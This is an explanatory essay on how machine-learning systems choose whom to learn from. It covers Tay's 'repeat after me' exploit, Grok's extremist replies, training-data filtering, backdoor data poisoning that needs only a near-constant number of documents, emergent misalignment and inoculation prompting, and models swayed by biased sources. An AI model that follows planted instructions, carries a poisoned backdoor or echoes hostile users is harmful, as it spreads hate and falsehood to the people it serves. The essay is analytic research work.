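# Which sources should a machine trust? Learning from the public without a notion of moral standing

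## Tay and the problem of whom to learn from

Machine-learning systems learn much of what they use from the public. A chatbot learns language from text that strangers wrote, and its developers use ratings from users to adjust how it behaves. Some researchers want machines to learn moral values in a similar way, by watching people and asking them questions. The sources of this material are people, accounts and websites. Some know their subject, some are joking or in a hurry, some want to do damage, and some sincerely hold views that almost nobody would want a machine to adopt. A machine that has only their writing to go on must determine how far to trust each source, unless its designers decide in advance.

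Tay is the best-known early case in which nobody settled whom a machine should learn from. Microsoft released this chatbot on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it about 16 hours later, after it had posted racist, sexist and antisemitic messages. Commentators still describe Tay as the machine that the internet taught to hate, although it is doubtful that "taught" is the right word. They brought it up again in July 2025, when xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the same platform.

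### What went in and what came out

Microsoft's research division and its Bing search team built Tay to imitate the speech of a 19-year-old American woman, for an audience aged 18 to 24. The company called it an experiment in "conversational understanding". According to International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*, Tay's website said that the bot would get smarter the more people chatted with it, "so the experience can be more personalized for you". MIT Technology Review counted over 50,000 followers and more than 96,000 tweets.

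According to Tay's information page, quoted in The Washington Times (2016), Microsoft built the chatbot by mining "relevant public data" and adding material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. Microsoft said it had "modeled, cleaned, and filtered" the public data. The developers also wrote fixed replies for touchy subjects. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* mentions one about Eric Garner, who died in 2014 after New York police put him in a chokehold, and Tay had another for Gamergate, an online harassment campaign against women in the games industry. Once live, Tay also took in every message that users sent. According to the AI Incident Database, it collected personal details such as nickname, gender, favourite food, postcode and relationship status to personalise its replies.

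The hostile part of that live input is well documented because the people behind it discussed it on a public message board. Russell Thomas, then a doctoral student in computational social science, reconstructed the day on his blog, Exploring Possibility Space (2016). The first thread about Tay on /pol/, a section of the anonymous forum 4chan whose members enjoy provoking people, opened at 11:00. For nearly six hours its members baited the bot more or less at random. They got some laughs, but on Thomas's reading nothing they wrote changed Tay's behavior. At about 16:50 a user stumbled on an undocumented command that made Tay post whatever text came after "repeat after me". Five minutes later somebody posted instructions on 4chan, with proof that the trick worked.

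BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* includes an exchange in which a user tried to goad Tay into an antisemitic remark, and Tay answered that it was not one to comment on such issues. The same user then started the repeat game and got the remark. So Tay had some protection against producing bad replies of its own, but the repeat command bypassed it. A picture game had a similar flaw. Users could send a photograph, and Tay would circle a face in it and write a message over the top, even if the face was Hitler's.

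Tay also posted offensive tweets that nobody had told it to repeat. When asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, it replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, it replied that it "was made up". The Verge's *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole* (2016) found that Tay had called feminism a "cult" and a "cancer" and tweeted "i love feminism now" within the same 15 hours. Tay also produced both a warm compliment and a sneer about Caitlyn Jenner, the former athlete who had come out as a transgender woman the year before, without being told to repeat either.

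### Did Tay learn from its users?

Most accounts attribute both sets of tweets to teaching. BuzzFeed News wrote that Tay absorbed the abuse as part of its learning process. IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019) says that Tay internalised what the trolls taught it and repeated it later, and gives the Gervais answer as the example. Neither article supports this with evidence from inside the system.

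Microsoft gave little detail either. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised and blamed a "critical oversight for this specific attack", but, as PCWorld noted, he did not say how the attack worked. He did say that AI systems feed off both positive and negative interactions with people. A Tay developer quoted in Walker's *The Internet Turns a Chatbot Into a Nazi* (2016) said that Tay learned to speak to each user more appropriately, which could mean only that it remembered someone's nickname. These statements don't explain whether a message from one person could change the replies that another person got, how quickly that could happen, or whether Tay gave every account the same weight.

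Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) announced the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine-learning systems that the company had prepared with the research organisation MITRE and eleven other contributors. According to the catalogue's "Tay Poisoning" entry, as copied on Hack Liberty's *Case Studies Page*, Tay used its conversations with Twitter users as training data. Microsoft was in a position to know this, but the only source the entry lists is Lee's 2016 blog post. According to MITRE's later database, which PromptRiskDB copies, the dictated language also skewed Tay's dataset, and Tay then repeated it unprompted to innocent users. This may be true, but the entries don't show how anyone established it.

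One objection to all this is that Tay mostly repeated what users typed, and so reveals little about learning. Davi Ottenheimer, who writes about computer security, argued in flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me* (2016) that trolls had found a back door and typed words into it, and that learning had nothing to do with it. He reports going through tens of thousands of tweets and finding that the offensive ones were "almost always" dictation. He posted only a small, non-random sample, so readers can't check the count. The Verge did its own search and concluded more mildly that "many" of the nastiest tweets came from copying.

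Thomas argued the same case more carefully and looked for evidence against it. It would be evidence of real learning if a phrase that a troll dictated in the afternoon turned up that evening, undictated, in a reply to someone unconnected. Thomas had at first written that this was happening, and that Tay took dictated text into its language system and reused it. He withdrew the claim in an update because he had searched and found no instance. He thought the Gervais line read like ordinary machine-made text from a large body of writing, with Hitler, totalitarianism and atheism slotted into a stock sentence, and that a question about Christianity might have produced a harmless line of the same shape. Bailey makes a related point in *Tay and the Dangers of Artificial Stupidity* about bots that learn from conversations. If such a bot is asked whether a woman should work in technology, its answer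 is just the most common response to that question in its data. The contradictory tweets about feminism fit this account better than the idea that trolls were steadily pushing the bot in one direction, but a handful of tweets picked out by a reporter can't settle the question.

The objection is mostly right about the tweets that made Tay famous. Thomas's search covered only tweets that were still public after Microsoft had begun deleting them, so it doesn't prove that Tay learned nothing from its users. But nobody has produced an example of it doing so, and the case is poor evidence that a few hours of trolling can corrupt a learning system.

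Tay is still relevant to the choice of sources. A repeat command is the most extreme form of trust, since the bot publishes whatever it receives in its own name without checking who sent it. The tweets that nobody dictated are, if anything, more awkward for Microsoft if trolls only got Tay to repeat their words than if they taught it. If the Gervais line and the Holocaust answer did not come from trolls that day, they probably came from the public data, which Microsoft had cleaned and filtered without time pressure, and whose authors had no idea that they were teaching anyone.

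Some bots do learn from the people who talk to them. Thomas reproduces a comment from a developer whose chatbot turned racist a day or two after he switched it on. He went through the logs and traced the change to one particularly vitriolic user. He left the bot running to see whether it would recover, and some months later it was much better but still occasionally said something racist. Although this is a single anecdote from a comment thread, it includes an identified source and a lasting effect, both of which the Tay record lacks.

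### Xiaoice and a different public

Microsoft had some reason to expect better. Since late 2014 it had run a similar chatbot, Xiaoice, on Weibo and other Chinese social media. Lee wrote that this experience made the company wonder whether such a bot would be as captivating in a "radically different cultural environment". The extent of Xiaoice's use is a little unclear, since Lee put it at 40 million people and Silicon UK at 40 million conversations, which is much less. Xiaoice had no scandal like Tay's. Santa Clara University's *A Tale of Two Chatbots* cites reports of users who turned to it after a broken heart or a lost job, and who often told it they loved it.

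Tay and Xiaoice differed in more than their users, so comparing them is not a natural experiment in how the public affects a bot. Tay targeted one age group and Xiaoice did not. In its statements about Tay, Microsoft did not say whether Xiaoice had a repeat command, or how heavily its operators filtered its replies. If only Tay had the command, that alone could explain most of the gap between their results. Peter Bright of Ars Technica, quoted in the Santa Clara article, was inclined to attribute the gap to the broader environment. *TayTweets with Trolls*, a student write-up from Harvard, speculated about free speech, which Americans have and Chinese users mostly don't. Nobody tested either idea.

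The comparison does support the smaller conclusion that a bot's clean record with one group of users is weak evidence of how it will behave with another. Xiaoice's users wanted company, so Microsoft could learn almost nothing from its record about how a similar bot would behave among people who wanted to see it fail.

### An attack, or an accident waiting to happen?

Microsoft first publicly blamed a "coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills", in a statement printed in TechRadar's *Microsoft's chat bot is yanked offline*. In his post, Lee called it a coordinated attack by a subset of people who had exploited a vulnerability, and he accepted full responsibility for not foreseeing the possibility. The 4chan threads only loosely support the word "coordinated", since they show a tip that spread quickly, with no sign of much planning.

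Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky (2017), in *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming*, don't accept that this was a forgivable oversight. They define learning software as any software that changes its own program in response to its interactions. Ordinary software stops changing at release, so somebody on the team understands it well enough to trace an error to the code that produced it. Learning software goes on changing after release, often inside a neural network whose workings its developers can't read. The developers therefore can't know what it will do, but they can know that it will at some point do something they didn't anticipate, and they have to plan for that before the public uses it. Miller et al. write that ignorance of a program's future behaviour "is no excuse". They also use Lee's defence against him, arguing that Microsoft's filtering, user studies and stress tests show that the company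 knew harm was possible.

From this they derive four duties for developers. Developers should control the early learning environment, using volunteers and regulated input. There should be better law, and review boards like those universities use for experiments on people. Developers should be open about what they don't know about the system, and they should test and filter more than they would for ordinary software. Most practically, they point out that if Microsoft's staff had read each of Tay's first-day tweets before it went out, the public would have seen none of the abuse, and the attackers could not have told whether their attacks were working.

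The paper assumes that Tay learned its bad language, but the evidence doesn't show this. If the cause was a leftover rule, as Thomas thinks, then Tay was ordinary software with ordinary bad quality control, and no theory of learning software is needed to condemn it. The charge that Microsoft should have foreseen the abuse still holds, and is probably stronger, because anyone can predict what people on Twitter will do with a bot that repeats things on command. The day after the launch, Ingram (2016) pointed out a precedent in *Microsoft’s Chat Bot Was Fun for Awhile*. A year earlier, the website Gawker had put a retweeting bot of Coca-Cola's to embarrassing use. Tay's prepared replies on Garner and Gamergate also show that Microsoft expected some hostility, but it guarded against only certain subjects.

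Miller and colleagues come closest to the problem of sources when they observe that people on Twitter judge a speaker's credibility, and that Tay "had no way to ascertain the credibility of those who manipulated it". They suggest that a bot able to evaluate its senders might have escaped manipulation, but they don't say how it would evaluate them. Their example is Candid, a social network whose software scored posts as positive or negative and held back those beyond a cut-off. Because that software judged only the text, it would stop a slur but let through a politely worded falsehood, whoever sent it.

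Microsoft took the same approach with Tay's successor, Zo, which ran from 2016 to 2019. Zo shut down conversations about contentious topics, including politics and religion, and left the chat if the user persisted. This avoids the problem of whom to believe about a subject by refusing to discuss it, but it meant that a user with something decent to say about religion got the same treatment as a bigot. The Future of Life Institute's *Tay the Racist Chatbot* (2016) had pointed out within days of Tay's launch that limits on what a system can learn keep out good lessons along with bad ones.

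### Standing, moral status and reliability

Tay's design resembles two serious proposals for machines with moral views, though Microsoft never meant Tay to have any. In value learning, an AI infers what it should aim for from human behaviour, statements or ratings, instead of being given a fixed goal. In bottom-up ethics, which Tay resembles more closely, a machine learns its morals from its dealings with the world and the people it meets, much as children do.

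Seth Baum, of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, examines bottom-up ethics in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a paper on machines that would follow society's combined moral views. He quotes proponents who want machines to emulate "morally praiseworthy human behavior". Somebody has to separate the praiseworthy behaviour from the rest before the learning starts. In Baum's terms, a person has standing if the process that sets an AI's values counts that person's ethical views. He argues that designers cannot leave the choice of who has standing to the machine, and he mentions Tay in a footnote as a system that gave standing to the Twitter users who interacted with it.

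Taken strictly, the remark overstates what Tay learned, since a bot that posts dictated text hasn't acquired values from anyone. But it does describe the arrangement. No one at Microsoft decided that members of /pol/ should have a say in how Tay talked; they had one because they could send it messages. On any system that learns equally from every message, someone who writes a hundred times has a hundred times the influence of someone who writes once. People who never write have no influence, so the game developer Zoë Quinn, whom Tay insulted by name, had no say unless she joined the conversation.

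Quinn's case also shows why standing differs from moral status. Someone with moral status is owed consideration for their own sake. A newborn baby has it, despite having no ethical views to count. Quinn had it whether or not she ever wrote to Tay, which is why the insult wronged her as well as embarrassing Microsoft. The trolls had it too. Leaving their tweets out of the training data would not have changed that, because one can refuse to learn from people without denying that they matter. People easily move from one idea to the other, usually by reasoning that since everyone matters equally, everyone's input should count equally. Perhaps it should, as votes do in an election, but that conclusion needs a separate argument.

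Reliability is a further property, the probability that a source's label or statement is correct. It applies only to questions that have a correct answer. The Holocaust happened, and a source that denies it is unreliable on that question whatever its standing. It is much less clear that there is a correct answer to how the self-driving car in Baum's example should trade its passengers' time against pollution that affects everybody else. Those with standing may have to settle a disagreement about that. Reliability also varies by subject, so a good chemist may be a poor guide to history. Very low reliability can be useful too. Someone who always answers yes-or-no questions wrongly is as informative as someone who always answers them correctly, provided the learner knows to reverse the answers.

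### Careless, hostile, and sincere with bad values

Sources go wrong for different reasons, and the reason matters because a fix for one fault can fail to help with another or make it worse.

A careless source makes unintended mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong answer or passing on a rumour. If people make these mistakes independently, combining many answers reduces their effect. For example, if eleven people each have a 70 per cent chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, their majority will be right about 92 per cent of the time.

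A hostile source supplies bad material on purpose. If six accounts that have agreed to give the wrong answer join the eleven, a correct majority among the seventeen needs at least nine of the original eleven to be right, which happens only about 31 per cent of the time. Majority voting fixed the problem of carelessness, but a coordinated group can exploit it. Instructions and warnings help people who want to do the task well, but, as the Future of Life Institute observed about Tay, a warning would not stop those who corrupt a system "intentionally or recklessly". Measures that make the attack harder or less rewarding do help, such as capping the number of messages that count from one account, watching for accounts that act together, or reading tweets before they go out.

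Those measures do little about a source that is sincere but has bad values. A man who believes that some ethnic group is inferior may write under his own name, say the same thing year after year, coordinate with nobody, and be perfectly accurate about football and the weather. He passes every check for spam and collusion. Where his opinion is common, a machine that follows the majority will adopt it, and Baum cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry that "large segments of humanity have base or evil preferences". The remaining option is to exclude some views, or some people's views, which is a moral decision. Baum points out that this is risky because ideas about who is mad or unfit have changed a great deal over the centuries, and today's ideas may not be right.

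Each remedy also does harm when applied to the wrong kind of source. Excluding the careless along with the bigots loses people whose only fault is haste. A filter that flags accounts posting the same opinion at the same time will catch a troll raid, but it may also catch a congregation or a patients' group whose members simply agree. A designer would therefore want to know which kind of source wrote a message before acting on it, but often can't tell from the message. Tay received the same kind of text from everyone who fed it lines that evening, though some presumably wanted to embarrass Microsoft, some were bored and joining in, and a few may have meant every word.

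## Learning from web text: how the source is lost and how it can be restored

Microsoft never published how Tay's training used the public data it had collected, but the method behind today's language models is well known. In pretraining, a model works through a very large body of text, most of it from the web, and learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it. Developers then usually fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. Both stages normally use the next-token loss. For a passage of tokens x₁, x₂, … and a model with parameters θ, it is

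L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p_θ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The loss for that token is zero if the model was certain of it, and grows quickly as the probability falls. Training adjusts θ to minimize the total loss over all passages. The formula has no term for who wrote a passage, whether they knew their subject, or whether they were joking. A passage that appears on a hundred sites counts a hundred times, unless the developers remove the copies.

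Suppose that 90 out of 100 writers who begin a sentence with "The moon landings were" continue with "real" and the other ten with "faked", and that nothing earlier in their texts distinguishes the two groups. The model's average loss on that word is lowest, at about 0.33, if it gives "real" a probability of 0.9 and "faked" 0.1. Giving "real" 0.99 and "faked" 0.01 would be closer to the truth about the moon landings, but would raise the loss to about 0.47, because the ten passages that said "faked" would each add a large penalty. Training therefore favours predicting what people write, and favours the truth only to the extent that people write it.

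Authorship does matter where it helps prediction. Different kinds of writer continue the same sentence differently, so the best possible prediction is a weighted average over the kinds of writer, s, who might have produced the text so far:

p(next token | text) = Σₛ p(s | text) × p(next token | text, s)

To predict well, a model must behave roughly as if it calculated this sum, though it doesn't have to do so explicitly. If the writer has complained about a film studio and a cover-up, they probably believe the hoax theory, and "faked" becomes the better guess, but if they have cited mission reports, "real" is the better guess. The model learns to continue each text as it began, so it can imitate reliable and unreliable writers equally well.

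Models do seem to pick up cues about credibility in this way. *Do You Trust Me?* (Yeo, Churina and Jaidka, 2026) examined three models of seven or eight billion parameters and found that their internal activity differed between narratives that people find trustworthy and those they don't. A simple linear classifier could detect the difference. Fine-tuning refined this signal without reorganising it, which suggests that it dates from pretraining. But the signal tracks perceived trustworthiness, and it was most strongly associated with fairness, certainty and a writer's acceptance of responsibility. Swindlers can also write with certainty, so a model that had learned this signal perfectly could still be bad at identifying who is right.

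### Filters as decisions about trust

Because the loss treats every passage alike, developers largely decide whom a model will learn from when they choose its training data. They usually call this quality filtering and treat it as a cleaning step. Some cleaning is necessary, since much of the web is boilerplate, computer code, pornography and spam.

For GPT-2 in 2019, OpenAI built a corpus called WebText from the text of web pages that users of the social site Reddit had linked to in posts with at least three upvotes, according to *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022). This makes Reddit's users a trusted seed, a small set of people whose judgement determines which other sources are trusted, although nobody had checked their judgement. In 2016, 71 per cent of them were men and 59 per cent were between 18 and 29. People also upvote links because they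 are funny or because they make them angry. OpenAI did not release WebText, so Gururangan and colleagues studied an open copy, in which one per cent of the web domains supplied 75 per cent of the documents. The BBC and The Guardian supplied the most.

A year later, for GPT-3, OpenAI trained a classifier to rate the quality of text. Gururangan and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description. They used samples of Wikipedia, books and the WebText copy as examples of good text and a random sample of the web as examples of bad text, then trained a simple statistical model to tell the two apart by their words and short phrases. Their model sorted about 92 per cent of unseen test text correctly. The score it gives a new document in effect estimates how much the document resembles Wikipedia, a book or a page that Reddit users liked.

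They then ran this filter on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. They used the schools' locations to compare the scores with census data, and found that the filter gave higher scores to papers from larger schools and from wealthier, more urban and better educated areas. Each of these effects is small when the others are held constant. For example, where local house prices were twice as high, the average score was only one percentage point higher. All the factors together explained about 14 per cent of the variation between schools. Subject matter had much larger effects. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than one about food. Using "I" or "you" lowered the score by five points.

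The filter does not seem to keep out falsehoods, which would have been one defence of its preferences. Gururangan and colleagues used it to score some 17,600 articles from news outlets that a media-rating site had judged high or low in factual reliability, and found no significant difference between the two groups. This is to be expected, since an outlet that publishes false stories in ordinary newspaper prose resembles Wikipedia and the BBC in vocabulary, which is what the filter responds to. The filter's scores also had little relation to examiners' marks on 12,100 English-language test essays. The essay question predicted the filter's score far better than the examiner's mark did.

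So GPT-3's filter selected sources on grounds that had little to do with reliability. It also affected whose outlook the model would be trained on, because a text that never enters the corpus can't influence the opinions or manners in the model's output. In Baum's terms, this is a decision about standing, though the people who made it thought they were removing junk. Gururangan and colleagues argue that no corpus suits every purpose and that developers should record which criteria they used and why, but they don't conclude that filtering should stop.

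By 2025 the methods had developed, but the principle was much the same. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) describes several layers of filtering in current use. Developers apply rules of thumb and remove duplicates, and many then use a classifier to select documents that resemble a favoured collection, as OpenAI did. DCLM-Baseline, which Gao and colleagues call the best-performing open corpus, was built with such a classifier. Some developers, including Meta's Llama 3 team, have used a large language model to score each document for a quality such as being "educational", which takes more computation.

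An "educational" score may be a better guide to reliability than resemblance to Wikipedia. But the grading model learned what counts as educational from web text that somebody had already filtered, plus a short instruction, so the decision about what to trust was partly made earlier and is harder to inspect. Text can also be clear and well organised enough to seem educational and still be wrong. Developers tend to compare filters by how well models trained on the remaining text perform on benchmarks. Gao and colleagues compare corpora by an average over ten tests, only one of which, TruthfulQA, is about resisting common falsehoods. Commercial developers seldom publish their filters in any detail, so outsiders mostly can't tell how the training text for the leading models of 2026 was filtered.

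### When a few documents are enough

Filtering improves the average document, but a few hostile documents that slip through can still affect the model, even among billions of honest ones. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found this for data poisoning, which means placing material in training data to change what the trained model does, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. In this case the aim was a backdoor, a hidden rule that changes the model's behaviour when a particular cue appears in its input.

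Earlier work assumed that an attacker needs to control some percentage of the corpus, which would make large models very hard to attack. Souly and colleagues pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters, increasing the amount of text in proportion to model size, from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed for the attack stayed nearly constant, so the share needed in the largest corpus was roughly one forty-third of the share needed in the smallest. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning.

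The next-token loss suggests why dilution fails here. Honest documents hardly ever contain the cue, so adding more of them doesn't correct what the model has learned to write after it. Dilution would probably work better against an attacker who wanted to change what a model says about a popular subject, because the model would also train on thousands of honest passages about that subject. Souly and colleagues' largest model was small by the standards of 2026, and the number of poisoned documents needed may not stay constant for much larger models. Even so, a developer can't assume that a corpus is safe because 99.9 per cent of it is clean.

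### Putting the source back

Filtering either keeps a document or discards it. A less drastic approach would keep the document and label it with its source, so that the model could learn differently from Wikipedia than from 4chan. Two groups of researchers have tried versions of this.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model learns more from a source that has proved useful before. They fine-tuned Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, on questions and answers about famous people, with each name replaced by a meaningless alias. Separate documents defined the aliases, stating for instance that "xyz" meant Cleopatra. Every definition carried one of two tags, which were random strings so that the model would have no existing associations with them. Definitions with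 the first tag always matched the questions and answers (the right answer to a question about what xyz did was "queen"), while definitions with the second tag never did.

In the next stage they trained the model on definitions of new aliases, again with both tags, but without questions that could confirm or refute them. The model then answered questions about the new aliases more accurately if the definition had carried the reliable tag. Its training loss was almost the same on both kinds of definition, so it had learned to predict their wording about equally well. But it treated the definitions with the reliable tag as true to a greater extent, and it learned to do this from the ordinary loss, without a special term for trust.

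How this happens is still uncertain. Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured how each document would change the model's parameters. With the reliable tag, learning a definition moved the parameters in much the same direction as learning the corresponding answers. The two directions were less similar with the unreliable tag. The first stage of training may have left the model in a state where learning a reliable-looking statement also affects its answers to related questions, but learning an unreliable-looking one does not.

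The experiment also shows how such trust can go wrong. When the reliable tag was correct for 95 per cent of the people, the model absorbed the occasional false definition from the good source better than the occasional true one from the bad source, even though the questions and answers in its training data contradicted the false one. Someone who wanted to plant a falsehood could therefore improve their chances by being accurate for a while first. "Reliable" here only means that a source agrees with the rest of the training data, and Krasheninnikov and colleagues point out that a widespread conspiracy theory could also produce that agreement.

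These results warrant caution because the effect was small and all the data was artificial. The effect also appeared in other language models and even in an image classifier, but it depended on word order and vanished if the person's name didn't come last in the definition. One result conflicts with the rest. When asked directly whom an alias stood for, the model did better with definitions that had a tag it had never seen before than with those that had the reliable tag. Krasheninnikov and colleagues say they can't explain this, though the reliable tag did do better when they ran both stages of training together.

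They also looked for a trace of the tags inside the model. With their standard word order, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity during a question couldn't identify which tag the relevant definition had carried. This is weak evidence, but it suggests that the source affected how much the model learned and was then lost. If so, a developer who later discovered that a trusted source had been lying couldn't simply have the model disregard what it had learned there. Khalifa and colleagues, whose work Gao and colleagues mention, tried to make a model's knowledge traceable to the text it came from by adding an identifier after each training document.

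Gao and colleagues worked with real web pages. They put the address of the site, such as en.wikipedia.org, in front of each document during pretraining. If c stands for the address, the loss becomes

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | c, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

where the sum covers only the tokens of the document. The model is free to use the address but doesn't have to predict it. For the last tenth of training they left the addresses out, because a model that had always seen them did badly without them. A model of 1.6 billion parameters that had trained in this way on 160 billion tokens averaged 56.7 per cent on the ten tests, against 55.7 for ordinary training on the same amount of text. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7.

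The addresses also gave users some control over the finished model. When Gao and colleagues put a trivia site's address in front of common-sense questions, the model answered 60.9 per cent of them correctly, compared with 53.6 per cent with the address of 4chan's boards and 54.7 per cent with no address. Starting with Wikipedia's address made the model's open-ended text less toxic. The model seems to have learned which sites are more reliable.

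A further test makes that reading doubtful. Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a meaningless string, always the same one for the same site, and the model's average score remained 56.7. The gain in learning therefore doesn't depend on anything the model has learned about the name "Wikipedia". The model may identify which groups of documents are useful and learn more from those, which would be a kind of trust. Or grouping the documents may just help it organise its knowledge better, whatever their quality. Gao and colleagues offer both explanations and don't choose between them. Model-written topic labels worked about as well as addresses, which favours the second explanation, since a label such as "gaming forum" is often little help in judging whether a particular writer is right.

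An address is also only as reliable as the person who attaches it. During training, the developer copies it from the record of where the page came from, but when the model is in use, anyone can type one. Gao and colleagues got better answers with factquizmaster.com, a site they had made up, and a hostile user could just as easily put Wikipedia's address in front of a lie.

### What a model infers about an author

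Most training text reaches a model without a label, but the text contains evidence about who would write it and why. Some of the clearest evidence that models use this information comes from emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned language models on a narrow set of examples in which an assistant supplied code with security flaws. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for example by promoting anti-human views. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, reproduced the effect and discuss a control from the original work, in which the wider misbehaviour was much weaker when the training examples presented the insecure code as teaching material.

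The training text contained the same flawed code in both cases, but the stated purpose differed. A model that only copied the text would have learned the same thing each time. The weighted average over kinds of writer explains the difference better. Suppose that before fine-tuning, a model gives a 1 per cent chance that the assistant in a text is malicious, and that a malicious assistant slips in a security flaw half the time while a well-meaning one does so one time in a hundred. After a single flaw, the chance that the assistant is malicious rises to about 34 per cent, which makes malicious answers on other subjects more likely too. But if a teacher has asked for a flawed example, both kinds of assistant would supply it, so the flaw is no evidence of malice. These numbers are invented, and fine-tuning doesn't literally carry out the calculation, but the example shows how a stated purpose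 could change what a model learns from the same code.

Tan and colleagues tested a related idea with a method they call inoculation prompting. During fine-tuning they put the sentence "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of every example, and at test time they left it out. This greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour, while the model still learned to write insecure code. Their explanation is that without the sentence, the model would infer malign intent from the examples and change its general character to match. With the sentence, that intent is already accounted for, so training changes the model's character less. A sentence of very similar form that didn't mention any fault in the code had no such effect, so the effect depended on the instruction's meaning.

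Tan and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on answers that expressed odd tastes, such as a fondness for solos on an out-of-tune recorder. The model became somewhat misaligned, which is awkward for the idea that models infer malice, because such tastes are not evil. The "evil assistant" sentence reduced this misalignment as well. The model may take eccentric taste as a sign of bad character, or it may learn something vaguer, such as that the speaker is no longer the polite assistant. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that the misbehaviour is broad but varies across questions, and that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning partly predicts where it will appear. This fits better with a model that already contains many possible characters than with one that has switched to a single evil one.

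Other researchers have looked for those characters inside the models. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an internal feature, the "toxic persona", that pushes a normal model towards misaligned answers when researchers activate it artificially. Quotations from morally questionable characters activate it most among the pretraining documents. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did similar work on four open models in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. Strengthening single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 per cent of the time, and adjusting features in the other direction brought misaligned models almost back to normal. When the team searched a million web documents for text connected with these features, they kept finding stories about villains and domination.

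This doesn't prove that fiction made the models worse, because a document can activate a feature without having created it. But it does make it harder to say what a reliable source is. An honest, careful and morally admirable novelist can still write a convincing poisoner. A filter that judged the site or the author would keep the novel, and rightly, since a model should be able to understand wicked characters. The risk is that the model adopts the poisoner's voice as its own, which depends on later training as much as on the book.

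The remedy is also less complete than it first appeared. Tan and colleagues found that a simple instruction such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out the wider misbehaviour in inoculated models. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) confirms this for GPT-4.1 under several instructions, most of which neither mentioned insecure code nor asked for anything malicious. A model can thus pass a standard test and still misbehave in a setting that resembles its training. This is roughly what one would expect on the account in terms of authors, because inoculation teaches the model when the bad character speaks without removing its ability to write as that character.

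### Trust at reading time

Search results, adverts, emails and other people's posts also enter a trained model's context, the text available to it when it writes an answer. The model can go wrong by treating them as true, even if its training was sound.

In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok praised Hitler and posted other antisemitic messages on X. In a public apology on 12 July, xAI blamed a change to code upstream of the language model, not the model itself. The change had restored old instructions, including ones to match the tone and context of the post Grok was replying to and to keep the reply engaging. According to xAI, extremist posts by users could therefore draw extremist replies for 16 hours. xAI removed the instructions. The explanation is plausible, because a model that can continue any writer's text can easily be led to continue a bigot's. But it comes from the company with the most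 to lose, and xAI didn't explain why a few lines about tone were enough to override whatever Grok's training had taught it about Hitler. Grok composed its own replies in the spirit of what it read, whereas Tay's repeat command had published strangers' words directly.

Grok's instructions encouraged it to go along with the people it was answering. Researchers have since tested whether models without such instructions discount a source that has a reason to mislead. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, started from a psychological theory of how a sensible listener treats advice. It assumes that a speaker chooses what to recommend according to a mixture of two rewards:

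R_joint = λR_L + (1 − λ)R_S

R_L is what the listener gains, R_S is what the speaker gains, and λ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the speaker cares about the listener. A sensible listener considers why the speaker would make the recommendation. Praise from a stranger who earns a large commission is weak evidence about the product, because the stranger would have praised it anyway.

In simple written scenarios the models did well. The adviser was a stranger, neighbour, friend or lover who stood to earn between nothing and $1,000 from the recommendation. Models without a separate reasoning stage adjusted their trust much as people do, and their judgements correlated with human ones at above 0.9. Reasoning models did less well, at 0.64 to 0.87. Wu and colleagues then gave the models transcripts of 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, and the correlation with the theory's predictions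 fell below 0.2. The motive was as plain as in the scenarios, but it was surrounded by friendly talk about the product. Instructing the models to consider the speaker's intentions and incentives improved the results considerably. The models seem able to discount a recommendation from someone who profits by it, but they often fail to do so unless something directs them to the motive.

Models also have preferences between kinds of source. Schuster (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 open models contradictory statements from invented sources and found that the models favoured governments and newspapers over individuals and social media. Repeating the statement from the less credible source could reverse the preference. In pretraining, a hundred copies of a statement count a hundred times because each copy adds to the loss. A similar effect within a single prompt is more surprising, because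 the prompt shows that the same source is repeating itself. Schuster's corrective method reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79 per cent while keeping most of the original preferences.

Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, measured how much hints from different sources, even a worthless one, change a model's answers to four-option multiple-choice questions. They added a hint, such as "My dog thinks the answer is" followed by one of the options, and sampled hundreds of answers with and without it. Three small open models chose the hinted answer more often whether the hint came from a professor, a friend or a dog. The professor had the most influence, and the friend and the dog had about equal influence.

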